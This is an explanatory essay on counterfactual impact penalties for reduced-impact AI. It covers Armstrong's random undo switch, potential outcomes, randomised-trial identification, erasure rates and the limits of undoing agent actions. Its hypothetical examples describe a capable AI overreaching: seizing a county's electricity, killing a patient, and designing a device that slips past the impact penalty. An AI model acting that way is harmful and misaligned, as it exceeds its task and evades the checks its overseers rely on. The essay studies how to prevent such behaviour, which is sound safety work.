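# Counterfactual impact measures for reduced-impact AI: what a random undo switch can and cannot identify

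## What is a reduced-impact AI, and what is the world without it?

A reduced-impact AI, sometimes called a low-impact AI, has an objective that combines a task with a penalty for how much the AI changes the world. AI safety researchers propose the penalty as a precaution. The task may be crude, or even dangerous if a very capable system pursued it without limit, and the penalty should keep such a system from disturbing much else.

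To say how much an AI changes the world, we have to say what the world would be like without it. Stuart Armstrong proposed passing the AI's output through a random event that occasionally erases it. What happens after an erasure stands in for the world without the AI. This resembles randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo, so the statistical methods of causal inference apply directly.

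### Limiting effects instead of listing forbidden ones

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts with ordinary instructions, such as making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account, or curing a person's cancer. A weak AI will carry these out roughly as its designers expect. A very powerful one could instead turn the Earth's resources over to paperclip production, shut down the internet to stop the spam, or kill the patient to get rid of the cancer. The standard remedy is to write exceptions into the goal. Designers forbid killing, then imprisonment, then any loss of happiness or perceived liberty. The list must grow as the AI becomes more powerful, because each new ability brings harms that nobody thought to exclude.

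Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Low impact* that such a list is a blacklist. Anything left off it counts as permitted, and it fails when the AI becomes able to affect something new. He illustrates this with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. An agent with a general reason to keep its impact small would have a reason to stop, even if nobody had written a rule about floods. Yudkowsky hopes that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. "Bad" and "important", by contrast, involve the full complexity of human values.

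Armstrong also had a more practical motive. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, he argued that a reduced-impact AI would give people time to correct errors and perfect their security. He mentioned one obvious shortcut, an AI that stops at a good-enough result instead of maximising, but reported that it had proved unlikely to work.

Some people doubt that a general notion of impact is easier to specify than a list. In the discussion under *Low impact*, a reader objected that nobody needs to write the list out, since the agent could learn to predict human judgments about what to avoid; the reply was that teaching the whole category might fail. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what humans value. Naiff and Goel (2023) give a supporting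 example in *Low-impact agency*. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will deviate noticeably within a billion years. If impact means displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial by comparison, so somebody has to tell the AI to count people and mostly ignore orbits. Reduced impact therefore lessens how much designers must specify but does not eliminate it. They must still say roughly which changes matter, but they need not say which of those changes would be good.

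### The objective, term by term

Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective as

U = u − μR.

The AI maximises U. The task utility u measures how well the AI does its job. The impact penalty R grows with the AI's effect on the world, and μ is a positive factor that converts units of impact into units of task utility. The AI computes R from its own predictions before it acts.

The task utility u must have an upper bound. Otherwise, some plan might produce enough extra paperclips to outweigh any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score near the maximum should not be too hard to reach, so that the AI gains little by going to extremes. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of a paperclip maker whose utility rises in proportion to the number of clips up to a thousand and then stays constant. A commenter there pointed out that if u lies between 0 and 1, and doing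 nothing scores 0 on both u and R, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected penalty μR exceeds 1, because doing nothing would score higher.

A bound alone does not remove the temptation to overreach, though, since an AI can always make itself a little more certain of its thousand clips. Take three invented plans, with u scaled so that a thousand clips score 1:

| Plan | Expected u | R | U if μ = 0.001 | U if μ = 10 | U if μ = 2,000 |
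|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the clips from stock | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.9900 | 0.98 | −1.01 |
| Seize the county's electricity first | 0.9999 | 0.88 | 0.9990 | −7.80 | −1,759.00 |

With μ at 0.001, the AI chooses the seizure because the extra certainty is worth more than the penalty. With μ at 10, it makes its clips from stock, and at 2,000 it does nothing. The useful range, from about 0.011 to 990, is wide only because the modest plan has such a small penalty. If that plan disturbed the world as much as the seizure did, no value of μ would select it. Armstrong and Levinstein take that possibility seriously: a designer might lower μ in a million small steps while the AI stays idle, and the next step might take it straight past useful work into dangerous behaviour.

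They also say that R, unlike u, has no upper bound. That holds for the general scheme, but some versions of R are differences between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If a designer used one of these versions and set μ below 1, the AI's penalty for any catastrophe would be smaller than its reward for finishing the task.

### Why the penalty needs a baseline

An AI has an impact only relative to some other course of events, its baseline, so R must measure change from that baseline. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states the general principle that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even when the other cause is only the absence of the first. For example, a drug's effect compared with a placebo may differ from its effect compared with a rival drug. An AI's impact may likewise depend on which baseline is used.

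A reduced-impact AI is better compared with how the world would develop without its actions than with the world as it stood when the AI started. Naiff and Goel explain that other people go on acting and nature goes on changing, so a comparison with the starting state would penalize the AI for elections and storms it did not cause, and the AI could lower its penalty by preventing them. A baseline without the AI's actions can assume either that the AI never acted or that it stops acting from now on. Stopping is a poor standard of harmlessness when a task is already under way, because a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a curve will crash. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on.

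The world without the AI is still not definite, because an AI can fail to exist for many reasons. Its designers might have run out of money, a government might have banned the research, or a fire might have destroyed the laboratory. Each of these worlds differs from ours before the AI would have started, and each would give a different R. The designers need a world where the AI is absent because of a very small event that leaves the earlier history unchanged.

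### Absence by chance: the master, the disciple and the wire

Armstrong already had a suitable device from another problem. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he wanted to make an AI indifferent to whether explosives under its hardware went off, so he tied the detonation to a random event X, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. He then grouped possible worlds by their history up to X, so that the worlds in each group diverge only at that event. He preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss because its probability stays constant and the AI cannot discover beforehand that X = 0 is impossible, a discovery that would make the calculation divide zero by zero.

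The 2012 post turns this event into an undo switch. In its thought experiment, a master AI can only write the source code S of a second AI, the disciple. The code travels down a wire to the place where it will run. On the way, a random event either leaves the code unchanged (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0). The designers set the probability of X = 1 high because they want a working disciple. Asking what would happen if nobody created the disciple then becomes asking what happens if X = 0.

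Before committing to any code, the master makes two forecasts for each candidate S. Using its present evidence e, it computes one probability distribution over future worlds on the supposition that X = 1, which Armstrong writes P(e,S,1), and another on the supposition that X = 0, P(e,S,0). The penalty R is some measure of the distance between them. For the invented plans, let R be the difference that X makes to the probability of a blackout in the county next month. Suppose that probability is 0.020 if the event erases the code (X = 0), whichever plan is chosen, since erased code does nothing. A disciple that works from stock might raise it to 0.021, so R = 0.001. A disciple that seizes the electricity might raise it to 0.900, so R = 0.880. A serious penalty would cover far more than blackouts, and choosing what to compare, and how, is a large problem in itself.

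Armstrong also explains the intuition behind the penalty in the 2012 post. Someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue can predict almost none of its moves, yet knows how the game will end, because its goal is the most informative fact about it. If an AI has little impact, knowing its goal should do little to help an observer predict the future, and the two forecasts should nearly coincide. Armstrong notes that the AI needs a sound model of what exists in the world and has to locate the event X in that model. He judges these difficulties simpler than those of other ways to define the world without the AI.

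Later versions drop the disciple. In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong has an electron travel down a slightly noisy wire and turn on a single AI. He uses B for everything known about the world before that moment, and defines "the AI existed" as X together with B, and "the AI never existed" as ¬X together with the same B. Armstrong and Levinstein keep this design. Their signal passes through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The AI starts if the signal gets through and otherwise stays off. They write ¬X for the interruption and call the AI low-impact if the world given X is not too dissimilar from the world given ¬X. They want the probability of X to be close to 1, which is compatible with this comparison because a conditional probability does not depend on how probable its condition is. The forecast for ¬X is equally well defined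 whether interruptions happen once in ten runs or once in a billion, as long as they are possible.

Both designs have the same logical form, so the same notation works for both. X = 1 means that the AI's output (its code, or its activity as a whole) goes through, and X = 0 means that it is undone.

A random switch makes erasure an event that sometimes happens, and when it does, anyone can observe what follows. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) suggested a neater method, in which a single AI models a world where a resistor takes its place and computes R relative to that model. That world exists only in the AI's model, so nobody can observe it. Armstrong's penalty relies only on the AI's forecasts and does not require anyone to observe the outcome. But he mentions in his 2012 post that designers might commit themselves to a million separate reduced-impact experiments,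 so that no single run would cause much of a stir. With a random switch in each, those runs would also amount to a very large controlled trial.

### Two possible outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians describe such a trial in terms of potential outcomes. For each case, let Y(1) be the outcome if the AI's output goes through and Y(0) the outcome if the switch erases it. Each case has both potential outcomes before the switch acts. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the individual effect of the AI on that case, and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over all cases.

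Imagine six towns, each with a paperclip factory, a disciple to run it and a switch of its own, and suppose that no factory affects another town. The outcome Y is the number of days in the following year on which the town's river fails a water test. Somebody who knew everything could fill in the whole table:

| Town | Y(1), output let through | Y(0), output erased | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
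| A | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 8 | +7 |
| D | 7 | 11 | −4 |
| E | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| F | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Mean | 11 | 10 | +1 |

On average the AI adds one bad day. No such summary describes Town C, where it would nearly double the number, or Town D, where it would spare the river four days. Now let the switches act, with a fair coin in each town for the sake of the example, and suppose that the output goes through in A, D and F:

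| Town | X | Y(1) | Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | ? | ? |
| B | 0 | ? | 9 | ? |
| C | 0 | ? | 8 | ? |
| D | 1 | 7 | ? | ? |
| E | 0 | ? | 9 | ? |
| F | 1 | 13 | ? | ? |
| Mean of visible entries | | 10.7 | 8.7 | |

Half of the potential outcomes are now missing, and the last column is empty. Towns C and E look almost alike, although the AI would have done serious damage in one and hardly any in the other. A different run of coin tosses would hide different outcomes, but always one in each row. If the designers followed Armstrong and made X = 1 nearly certain, almost all the missing outcomes would be in the Y(0) column.

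Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. A unit is whatever receives the treatment, here a town. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe her test score at the end, but not the score she would have had on the standard programme. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient named Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. Her doctors never learn that the new surgery would have killed her after one year.

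The emphasis in Holland's statement falls on "observe". He does not conclude that nothing can be known about the missing entries, and he describes two ways around the problem. The scientific solution assumes that some things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would have stayed dark otherwise, because it was dark a moment ago and lamps do not normally light themselves. The assumption is reasonable and no test can prove it; if the lamp had been flickering all evening, the confidence would vanish. The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and turns to the population. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so

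average effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0),

and some towns can supply information about the first mean while other towns supply it about the second. In the six towns the visible means differ by 2 and the true average effect is 1. The gap comes from the luck of the draw in so small a group, and it tends to shrink in a larger one if the switches satisfy certain conditions.

Holland also requires that each unit could have been exposed to either treatment; otherwise "the effect" has no meaning. A pupil's schooling can be a cause in this sense because she could have had another kind. Armstrong's device meets this requirement by construction. With a random switch, each town could have received the AI's output or gone without it, so Y(0) refers to something that might really have happened there.

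### Three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level covers questions of association, about which things tend to occur together. For example, a shop can notice that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss without having any theory of causes. The second level covers questions of intervention, about what will happen if someone acts to change something. The highest level covers counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

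The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the upper two levels with a headache. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about an intervention, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual. Suppose a clinical trial finds that 70 per cent of patients recover with aspirin and 50 per cent without it. Those figures are enough for a patient deciding whether to take the tablet. But a patient who took it and recovered still doesn't know whether the aspirin cured her, because many people recover without it and the trial doesn't show whether she would have been one of them.

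The same questions arise about the towns. A question about association is how often the river fails its test in towns where a disciple is at work. The answer can mislead. If the designers put their factories only beside rivers that were already dirty, disciples and dirty water would go together even if the disciples were harmless. A question about intervention is how many bad days to expect if the output goes through, compared with the number if the switch erases it, whatever sort of town it is. A counterfactual question starts from what happened in a town. In Town A, the output went through and the river failed on 12 days, and the question is how many of those days there would have been without the AI. In the notation of potential outcomes, this concerns the distribution of Y(0) among cases with X = 1 and Y(1) = 12. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes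 the top level of the hierarchy in this form, as one potential outcome given the other.

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states that a model that determines the answers to questions at one level also determines the answers at the levels below it, but that a question cannot in general be reduced to the level below.

The literature on reduced impact uses terms from more than one level to describe the world without the AI. Armstrong introduced the switch in 2012 as a way to define a counterfactual. Naiff and Goel also class the never-turned-on baseline as counterfactual, because the AI is in fact running. But Armstrong and Levinstein's formula compares ordinary conditional probabilities, which on their face express association. In a footnote, they concede that causal or counterfactual suppositions may be preferable for a reader interested in the consequences of X, but set them aside for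 simplicity. Randomised trials, meanwhile, are the standard way to answer questions about intervention. Which of these can we learn from a random switch: what goes together with the AI's output, what the output does on average when it gets through, or what it did to Town A?

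## Does a random switch reveal the average effect of an AI's actions?

A random switch reveals the average effect of an AI's actions if three assumptions hold. The proof is a few lines long and uses each assumption at a particular step, so it is easy to see what goes wrong when one fails.

### The proof and its assumptions

Let Y be the outcome that the designers observe in a case, such as a town's number of bad days. Write E[Y] for the mean of Y over all cases, and E[Y | X = 1] for its mean over the cases in which the switch let the output through. The claim is that

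E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

Designers can estimate the left side from their records. The right side is the average effect, which involves outcomes that nobody sees.

Statisticians call the three assumptions positivity, consistency and exchangeability. Positivity means that both branches are possible, so that the probability of X = 1 lies strictly between 0 and 1. Without it, one of the means on the left would be a mean over no cases at all. Consistency means that the observed outcome is the potential outcome of whichever branch occurred. In the notation used here, *Incremental causal effects* (2021) writes it as Y = X·Y(1) + (1 − X)·Y(0). Exchangeability means that X is independent of the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0). The proof is then:

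- E[Y | X = 1] = E[Y(1) | X = 1], by consistency.
- E[Y(1) | X = 1] = E[Y(1)], by exchangeability.
- E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(0)], by the same two steps.
- Subtracting gives E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which equals E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

Under exchangeability, X can still be related to Y. In the earlier example, Town A has two potential outcomes, 12 bad days and 10, before the switch acts. The coin determines which one we observe, but heads must not be more likely in towns where the numbers are high.

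The proof doesn't require a fair coin or an effect that is the same everywhere. It also works for events. If Y equals 1 when a blackout happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average effect is the difference the AI makes to the probability of a blackout. Armstrong's penalty is built from differences of this kind.

*On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) states the same result and notes that positivity and exchangeability hold by design in a randomised experiment. Randomisation does not guarantee consistency, which would fail, for example, if the disciple in one town dirtied the next town's river.

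Randomisation also protects only some comparisons. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) warns that the two groups are exchangeable at randomisation but may not be once an analyst selects cases by what happened afterwards. Suppose the designers drop every town whose factory closed during the year. If disciples tend to bankrupt the factories on the dirtiest rivers, the remaining towns with disciples will have cleaner rivers than those without, and the AI will look better than it is.

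Suppose the designers let the output through in exactly three of the six towns, chosen at random. Averaged over the twenty possible choices, the difference between the visible means is exactly 1 day, which is the true average effect and is consistent with the proof. But the difference for a single choice ranges from −1.7 to +3.7 days, so a small trial can get even the sign of the effect wrong.

A single run, however, gives the designers no information about what the AI did to Town A. Sandoval and colleagues use the standard Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observed outcome by the probability of its branch, counts the undone cases as negative, and averages the results. For Town A alone, with a fair coin, it gives 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 if the output goes through and −10 ÷ 0.5 = −20 if the switch erases it. These average to 2, the true effect on Town A, but the year happens only once,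 so the designers get either 24 or −20. If the switch erases only 1 per cent of outputs, they get either about 12 or −1,000.

### Forecasting both branches, or running the system many times

Armstrong's penalty does not need a trial, because the AI forecasts both branches from its own beliefs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped Armstrong with *The mathematics of reduced impact*, stressed this in the comments on the post. He also admitted that accessing the AI's beliefs and keeping such a system stable were huge problems.

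When the AI uses forecasts instead of data, errors in its model can carry over into the penalty. For the plan to make paperclips from stock, the AI put the probability of a blackout at 0.021 with its output and 0.020 without it, so R = 0.001. If it overestimated the ordinary risk of blackouts by the same amount in both branches, the error cancels and R is still right. But suppose the factory will overload a substation, which the AI has failed to foresee, and the true probability with its output is 0.060. Then R should be 0.040, but the AI will still compute 0.001. A perfectly random X doesn't correct this error, because nobody has run the experiment and observed the outcomes.

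The other way to use the switch is to run an actual trial in many towns. People then don't need to know how a disciple affects a river or trust the AI's assessment of itself, but the trial requires a great many runs. They also learn only about outcomes that somebody recorded, in places like those in the trial, and only after any harm has occurred.

The two uses can support each other. If the AI forecasts the effect of its output before each run, the designers can compare the average forecast with the difference measured in the trial. A gap too large to be due to chance means the AI's model is wrong somewhere. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right, because errors in opposite directions could cancel.

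### Learning that X happened, and making it happen

Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probabilities, which describe what someone should expect after learning whether the AI came on. In a footnote, they set aside for simplicity the question of what would happen if somebody made X true, which can have a different answer.

In the comments under his 2012 post, Armstrong gave an example in which a politician decides X after promising to let the AI's output through. If the politician erases the output anyway, the AI may infer that something has gone wrong, perhaps a brain tumour.

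In an invented example, the politician has a 1 per cent chance of being ill, breaks the promise half the time when ill, and breaks it 0.5 per cent of the time when well. An early election has a 90 per cent chance if the politician is ill and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The AI has no influence on any of this. An erasure raises the probability of illness from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, so the probability of an early election is 50 per cent given X = 0 and 10 per cent given X = 1. A penalty based on conditional probabilities would be 0.40 for an election that the AI did not affect.

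The causal comparison avoids the mistake. If somebody intervened to set X to 0, the politician would be no more likely to be ill, and the probability of an early election would be 10.8 per cent in both branches. With a random switch, conditional probabilities give the same answer, since a quantum event is independent of a politician's health. As in the exchangeability step of the proof, learning that X = 0 and making X = 0 lead to the same forecast when X is independent of the potential outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplification therefore introduces no error as long as X really is random, but can introduce a large one if it isn't.

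### Does X carry information of its own?

A LessWrong user doubted that any available X is random enough, giving the example of a photon that may or may not pass through a half-silvered mirror. On some interpretations of quantum physics, hidden variables determine in advance whether the photon passes through. Learning X would then reveal something about those variables, and they might also have large effects elsewhere in the world.

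Exchangeability doesn't require genuine chance, however. Classical physics may fully determine how a coin lands, but coin flips still work for assigning patients in a trial because whatever determines the landing is unrelated to the patients. Hidden variables would spoil the comparison only if they were connected with the outcome as well as with the photon. Designers can look for such a connection by checking whether the two groups of towns were alike before the switch acted, for instance in last year's water tests. Since they can't check everything this way, they can also take bits from several unrelated sources and let the output through when the number of ones is even. The result is independent of the outcomes if even one source is a fair coin unconnected with the other sources and with the towns.

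The same user's second objection is harder to answer. If the AI is unsure how photons and mirrors interact, an interrupted signal is evidence for theories on which interruptions are common. Suppose it gives 99 per cent credence to the standard theory, on which the switch erases 1 per cent of signals, and 1 per cent to a rival theory, on which it erases 10 per cent. The probability of the rival theory rises to 9.2 per cent given X = 0 and falls to 0.9 per cent given X = 1. Any event that would happen only if the rival theory were true then adds about 0.08 to R, whatever the AI does. The problem is worse when erasures are rare, because a surprising event is stronger evidence about the switch than an expected one.

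One could write the standard theory into the definition of X. The user anticipated this and pointed out that our physics may be slightly wrong. An AI might then design a device that is harmless under our theory but would destroy the world under the correct one, and its two forecasts would be the same.

To avoid this problem without committing to one theory, the AI can compare the two branches under each theory and then average the differences, weighted by its credences before X. *Incremental causal effects* gives this calculation for treatments randomised within groups; here, theories take the place of groups. The evidence about physics no longer affects the result, so the spurious 0.08 becomes 0. The dangerous device still counts, because if it would certainly destroy the world under a theory with 1 per cent credence, it adds 0.01 to the probability of catastrophe. The calculation misses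 the device only if the AI gives the correct theory zero credence, which is the ordinary problem of a wrong model.

The second objection hardly arises in a real trial, because the same laws of physics hold in the towns where the output got through and in the towns where the switch erased it.

### The effect depends on where the switch is

Every random switch measures the effect of whatever it blocks. Armstrong and Levinstein's switch determines whether the AI starts at all, so it measures the effect of running the AI, including its electricity use and people's reactions to a working AI. To limit those reactions, they suggest a sealed box that hides whether the AI is active. This is intended to leave only the impact of the AI's decisions, without the impact of its mere existence.

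In the 2012 design, the switch acts on the disciple's source code. The master AI exists in both branches, so the comparison excludes anything people do because they know about the master.

Christiano described another version in the comments. A single quantum measurement sets one switch that all the AI's actions go through, and if X = 0, none of them has any effect. The AI keeps running in a well-insulated box either way, and the penalty compares the world outside the box between the two branches over the next hour. After thirty minutes, people destroy everything in the box except one register, and they read the answer after the hour is up. Because the AI computes in both branches, the effects of its heat and electricity use largely cancel.

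These positions can give different numbers for the same machine. Suppose a disciple adds one bad day a year to the average river, and 0.4 of that day comes from warm water discharged by its computers. A switch on its existence would measure an effect of +1. A switch on its actions would measure +0.6, because the computers discharge warm water in both branches.

Designers could also toss a fresh coin for every action. Medical researchers do this in micro-randomised trials, which randomise repeatedly for each participant. *HeartSteps*, an example in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), randomised suggestions to be physically active. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies the method to an AI system. Researchers use these trials to estimate the causal excursion effect, which compares giving the treatment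 at some moment with withholding it, after the participant has followed the trial's usual schedule up to that moment. The outcome may come soon afterwards or at the end of the study. For end-of-study outcomes, *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) compares two policies that differ at only one decision point.

As *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out, this effect depends on how the trial randomises the other decisions. A disciple that controls a drain shows why. It sends one command to open the drain and another to close it. The river is fine if both commands get through, or neither, or only the command to close. If only the command to open gets through, the river has ten bad days. A single switch on the whole output finds an effect of 0. Now give each command its own switch:

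| Share of commands let through | Effect of "open" | Effect of "close" | Sum | Effect of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +1 | −9 | −8 | 0 |

With a separate switch for each action, opening the drain looks harmful because the trial sometimes blocks the command to close it. The effects of single actions need not add up to the AI's overall effect, and a designer who penalised each action separately would penalise the disciple for accidents the switches caused.

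A switch that can only block actions also cannot measure what an action would do where the AI proposes none. Suppose that disciples open a drain in 200 of 1,000 towns, and blocking shows that this adds three bad days per town. The average effect over all 1,000 towns is then 0.6 days. But the trial doesn't measure what opening a drain would do in the other 800, which the disciples may have left alone for good reason. Health researchers face a similar restriction when a participant is unavailable for treatment, for instance while driving. According to *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025), researchers can identify the effect only at the decision points where treatment was possible, unless they add further assumptions.

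### The treatment is whatever the AI chose

In a drug trial, everyone in the treated group takes much the same tablet, but a disciple may do something different in every town, and "the output went through" covers all of it. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, note that causal studies generally assume a treatment has only one version. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding as an example of the problem. Some mothers who start will continue for three months, others will stop sooner, and some will add formula. The babies' weights may differ as a result, so "starting breastfeeding" doesn't determine a single outcome.

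The proof still holds if Y(1) means the outcome when this AI's own output for this town gets through. The switch then measures the average effect of the mixture of outputs that the AI produces. This may be less than designers want, because the average can change when the mixture does. Suppose that 90 per cent of disciples work from stock, which adds 0.5 bad days, while 10 per cent build a second production line, which adds 5.5. The average effect is +1. If next year's disciples split evenly between the two plans, it will be +3, although neither plan has become more harmful.

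*Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2024) explains why estimating the effect of each specific output, rather than the average effect, is usually hopeless when the treatment is text. Positivity fails because most sequences of words would never occur in a given situation. For example, a sentence about a prince makes no sense in an essay about animals. The undo switch avoids this problem because it requires only that each output had some chance of getting through and some chance of being blocked.

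Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) suggest an intermediate option for a related setting in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They study chatbots and recommendation systems that choose randomly among possible items, and propose recording an item that the system could have shown but didn't, along with its probability relative to that of the item shown. Each interaction then becomes what they call a micro experiment, with a single participant.

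Designers of an undo switch could likewise keep a sealed copy of every output, including the erased ones. If the AI finishes its output before the switch acts, each town's plan doesn't depend on X, so the designers can validly compare towns where a second production line went ahead with towns where the switch stopped one. This comparison gives the effect of second production lines as this AI builds them, including whatever else it tends to do at the same time. Athey and colleagues interpret their estimates in the same way. The effect of friendly replies, for example, includes everything that tends to accompany friendliness in that system's replies.

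### What rare erasure costs

Armstrong wanted erasures to be rare. That does almost no harm to a forecast, but it leaves a trial with very little information about Y(0), because all of that information comes from the erased runs.

Suppose that half of all rivers fail at least one water test in a year without an AI, and that the designers want to detect a rise to 55 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding this one if it exists. Let q be the share of runs that the switch erases. The usual approximation for the number of runs is

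N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 / q + 0.55 × 0.45 / (1 − q)] / 0.05².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. The terms in square brackets represent the random variation in each branch.

| Share of runs erased | Total runs needed | Erased runs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,100 | about 1,560 |
| 10% | about 8,700 | about 870 |
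| 1% | about 79,000 | about 790 |
| One in a million | about 785 million | about 785 |

The designers need nearly 800 erasures, however many outputs get through. With fewer, they can't estimate accurately enough how often rivers fail without the AI, and further runs with the AI don't improve that estimate. Sandoval and colleagues express this as an effective sample size, the number of runs multiplied by the probability of the rarer branch, and prove that no method of constructing confidence intervals can improve on that scaling. Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples every number in the table.

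Armstrong's suggestion of a million experiments would be ample if the switch erased 1 per cent of outputs, since the designers could then detect a change of about 1.4 percentage points. If it erased one output in a million, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no erasures in the whole series, which would leave the designers with nothing to compare even though positivity held.

They could instead toss a fair coin during an early trial and make erasures rare once the AI is in regular use, but they would have to analyse the two periods separately. If rivers were dirtier during the trial, when half the outputs were erased, most erasures would come from the dirtier period, and pooling the data would make it look as if the AI had cleaned the rivers.

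## Is the undone branch really a world without the AI?

The proof in the last section assumes that an erasure leaves a town as it would have been without the AI. A perfectly random switch doesn't guarantee this. The AI's output may change something before the switch removes it, people may start another AI to replace the lost one, and AIs in other towns may affect this town anyway.

### Blocking an output and reversing it

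In Armstrong's designs, the switch erases the disciple's code in transit, before it can run, so nobody has to undo its effects. Many current AI agents use software tools to edit files, send messages or make payments. These actions take effect immediately, and the agents' operators try to undo any mistakes later. A designer could build a random switch the same way, by letting every output take effect, then tossing a coin for each and reversing the outputs that lose the toss.

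How well an undo works depends on the action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Deleting a new file exactly reverses its creation. An agent that has sent an email can only compensate for it by sending a correction. Settled payments and deletions of data with no backup cannot be reversed or compensated for. Better planning cannot make an action reversible after the agent has taken it.

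Some systems offer rollback, including two described in *POLAR* (2026). SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if a job fails. In STRATUS, an undo agent keeps a stack of past actions so that it can revert them. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability, and finds rollback of outside effects such as payments rarer still. Engineers working on crash recovery had already encountered this limit. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the outside world as the devices that cannot roll back. Crash-recovery systems often hold a message back until no failure could force them to revert the state behind it, so they block outside effects rather than reverse them.

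*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The paper's registry covers 536 tools that agents use, and it lists 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. These labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and they probably understate how hard the tools are to undo. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, also with AI help, he judged 67 of 148 tools harder to undo than the registry did, and 6 easier.

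A reversal that leaves something behind biases the measured effect. Let Y(undo) be a town's outcome when the output acts and somebody then reverses it. The trial measures

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(undo)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] − E[Y(undo) − Y(0)].

The last term is the average residue. If a disciple adds one bad day to the average river and a reversal removes only 0.7 of that day, the residue is 0.3 and the AI appears to add only 0.7 of a bad day.

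A reversal can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and somebody else later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all four versions of the test, whereas merging the saved copy with the later changes removed only the agent's edit. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with that starting state would not have revealed the loss.

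The same could happen in the towns. Suppose a disciple changes the maintenance schedule at a sewage plant, which gives the river one extra bad day. Engineers then enter an urgent repair in the same schedule. Restoring the old schedule cancels the repair and leaves the river with two more bad days than it would have had without the AI. The measured effect is 1 − 2 = −1, so the disciple appears to have made the river cleaner.

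Blocking avoids these problems only if the output stays secret. If an engineer reads an erased plan and carries it out, the switch has not blocked it. Designers who keep sealed copies of erased outputs, as the last section suggested, must therefore leave them sealed until they have recorded the outcomes.

### When people try again

Armstrong and Levinstein mention a different problem in a footnote. If the signal fails and the AI doesn't start, people will probably try again.

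Suppose that people replace a fraction r of erased AIs with equivalent ones, that they choose these cases independently of the potential outcomes, and that each replacement produces the outcome the original would have produced. Then

E[Y | X = 0] = r·E[Y(1)] + (1 − r)·E[Y(0)],

and subtracting this from E[Y | X = 1], which equals E[Y(1)], gives

measured effect = (1 − r) × average effect.

With r = 0.9, the measured effect is a tenth of the true effect. One extra bad day is measured as 0.1 extra bad days, so detecting it takes about a hundred times as many runs. Designers who know r can divide the result by 1 − r, but this also magnifies the random error.

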